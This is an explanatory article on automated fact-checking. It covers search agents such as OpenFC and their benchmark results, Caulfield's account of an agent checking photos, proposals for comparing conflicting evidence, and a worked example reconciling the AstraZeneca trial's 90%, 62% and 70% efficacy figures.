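An unsupported claim may be false, or nobody may have written about it yet. In their 2022 study of real fact-checks, Glockner and colleagues required a realistic test to use evidence that is sufficient to refute the claim and is not leaked from a fact-check. These conditions conflict for many false claims, because the fact-check is the first document to refute them.

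Their argument is strongest against programs that search once and look for a sentence that contradicts the claim. Search agents, which are language models that choose what to search for next, can work as a fact-checker does. For the claim about half a million sharks, an agent could trace the number to squalene and then look up the vaccines' ingredients, even if no page mentioned the claim itself.

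OpenFC is an agent of this kind. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose at each step between searching, opening a page and giving a verdict. During training, the model received a small bonus for reaching a correct verdict in few steps, but only if it took more than three, so that it would not learn to stop after the first result. The system blocks fact-checking sites and any page published after the claim, which comes close to meeting Glockner and colleagues' second condition.

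The table gives average accuracy on the three datasets that supplied OpenFC's training claims (AVeriTeC, SciFact and QuanTemp++) and on three that did not (ClaimPlus, ClimateFEVER and HealthFC).

| System | Datasets OpenFC trained on | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same tools, before training | 58.8% | 42.4% |
| OpenFC | 84.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 without search | 58.9% | 53.8% |
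| GPT-5.4 with its own search | 73.8% | 56.1% |

Training made a weak model much better at fact-checking, even on datasets it hadn't seen. But OpenFC's clear lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from the datasets it trained on, where it could also learn how each dataset's annotators chose their labels.

On AVeriTeC alone, OpenFC was right 75.4% of the time without retrieving any fact-checks, which suggests that many false claims can be refuted from earlier records. But more than half of AVeriTeC's claims are refuted, so guessing "refuted" is often right, and OpenFC's macro-F1 was only 52.2%. The model may also have read the fact-checks in training, which blocking websites can't undo. GPT-5.4's own search did not have these blocks, so some of its gain on AVeriTeC may come from finding the published verdict.

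In *Manual fact-checking is over* (November 2026), Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, describes how a newer agent checked 82 photos from X overnight. One showed two children in a shop, supposedly Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game in 2004. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would go on sale in June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. Neither source mentions the photo, but both conflict with the claim about it.

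Caulfield calls many of the checks brilliant and predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. The post is limited evidence because Caulfield built the agent, chose the examples, was the only judge and gave no count of errors. Many of the 82 checks relied on older fact-checks of the same or similar photos, which is useful but doesn't test Glockner and colleagues' argument. Caulfield also writes that the results still need human validation.

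So agents have weakened the argument where claims can be refuted by combining existing records, but not where someone must create a record by phoning an official, requesting a document or measuring something. Sprawdzam To gives the example of a rumour that a bridge has closed, which the authorities confirm an hour later. Until they do, the best verdict any program can give is "not enough information", even though the claim may be true.

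### Adding checks for contradictions

The systems above mostly compare each piece of evidence with the claim. They could also compare pieces of evidence with one another, as CLAIRE does for Wikipedia and CLASH does for policies. This would change the usual pipeline in four ways.

A program should keep searching after it finds a supporting passage, because stopping there can lead it to confirm a false claim, as it can with the contradicted labels in FEVEROUS. It should also search for what would be true if the claim were false. But extra text made CLASH's verifier worse and obscured the evidence in Bernardelle and colleagues' test. Removing irrelevant passages before the verdict would reduce this problem, as it did for RealTiCheck.

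**A fact-checking system should compare passages before giving a verdict.** RealTiCheck's 50 search results form 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs. Comparing only pages that answer the same question, out of its five, cuts this to 5 × 45 = 225. The system should then check whether differences in dates, places, groups of people or definitions explain each apparent conflict, as they did for most conflicts between drug studies. A simple threshold skips this step. If a quarter of the evidence is enough for "supported", a claim can get that label even when the other three-quarters contradict it.

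A fact-checking program should count ten articles that repeat one press release as a single source. To find such copies, it should follow links and quotations back to the earliest version. Estimates of reliability can then help rank the remaining sources.

If two credible sources still conflict, the program should refer the conflict to a person, show both passages, list what it has already ruled out, and suggest what might resolve it.

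The number of cases passed on has to stay small. Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) cites a survey of more than 100 fact-checkers worldwide. Three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year.

Researchers have tested parts of this design separately, but none of the systems described here combines all four changes. The results for "conflicting evidence" on AVeriTeC suggest that the comparison would be the hardest part to get right.

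### One vaccine claim, step by step

Usmanova and colleagues paraphrase an AVeriTeC claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. Its label is "supported", but a system found a passage with a figure of 70% and answered "refuted".

The paper does not name the vaccine, but the figures match the early results that AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford announced on 23 November 2020. Suppose a program checks the claim that day.

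Its first search finds a news report with the figure of 90%. An ordinary pipeline could stop there and answer "supported". If it had found a report with 70% first, it could have answered "refuted", as the system in the study did.

The program continues and finds three figures: 90%, 62% and 70%. They look contradictory, so it reads the text around each one. The 90% is for people who received a half dose followed by a full dose, the 62% is for people who received two full doses, and the 70% is for both groups together. The trial's results in *The Lancet*, published two weeks later, show how the figures fit:

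| Group | Ill among the vaccinated | Ill in the comparison group | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half dose, then full dose | 3 of 1,367 | 30 of 1,374 | 90% |
| Two full doses | 27 of 4,440 | 71 of 4,455 | 62% |
| Both groups | 30 of 5,807 | 101 of 5,829 | 70% |

Efficacy is 1 minus the ratio of the illness rate among vaccinated people to the rate in the comparison group. For the first row, that is 1 − (3/1,367)/(30/1,374), or 90%. All three figures can be correct, so the program should not report a contradiction.

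The program then traces the sources. On 23 November, news sites worldwide reported the 90% figure, but their reports all went back to the same announcement. The program should count them as one source with an interest in the result. *The Lancet*'s article later added peer review but no independent data, because it described the same trials.

No document available that day could settle whether the half dose caused the higher figure. Nobody in the half-dose group was over 55, so the cause might have been their age instead. The figure might also have been partly luck, since it rested on only 33 cases of illness. The program should pass this question to a person, who could ask the trial team or wait for more data.

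The person also has to choose the verdict. "Supported" is right if the claim means that one group in the trial had this result. If readers would take it to mean the vaccine as a whole, the claim leaves out the overall figure of 70%, and AVeriTeC's label for cherry-picking would fit better. The person can avoid the choice by explaining that the company reported 90% for people who received a half dose first and 70% overall. A program working in November could not have found the 76% efficacy that AstraZeneca reported in March 2021 from a separate, larger trial of two full doses.
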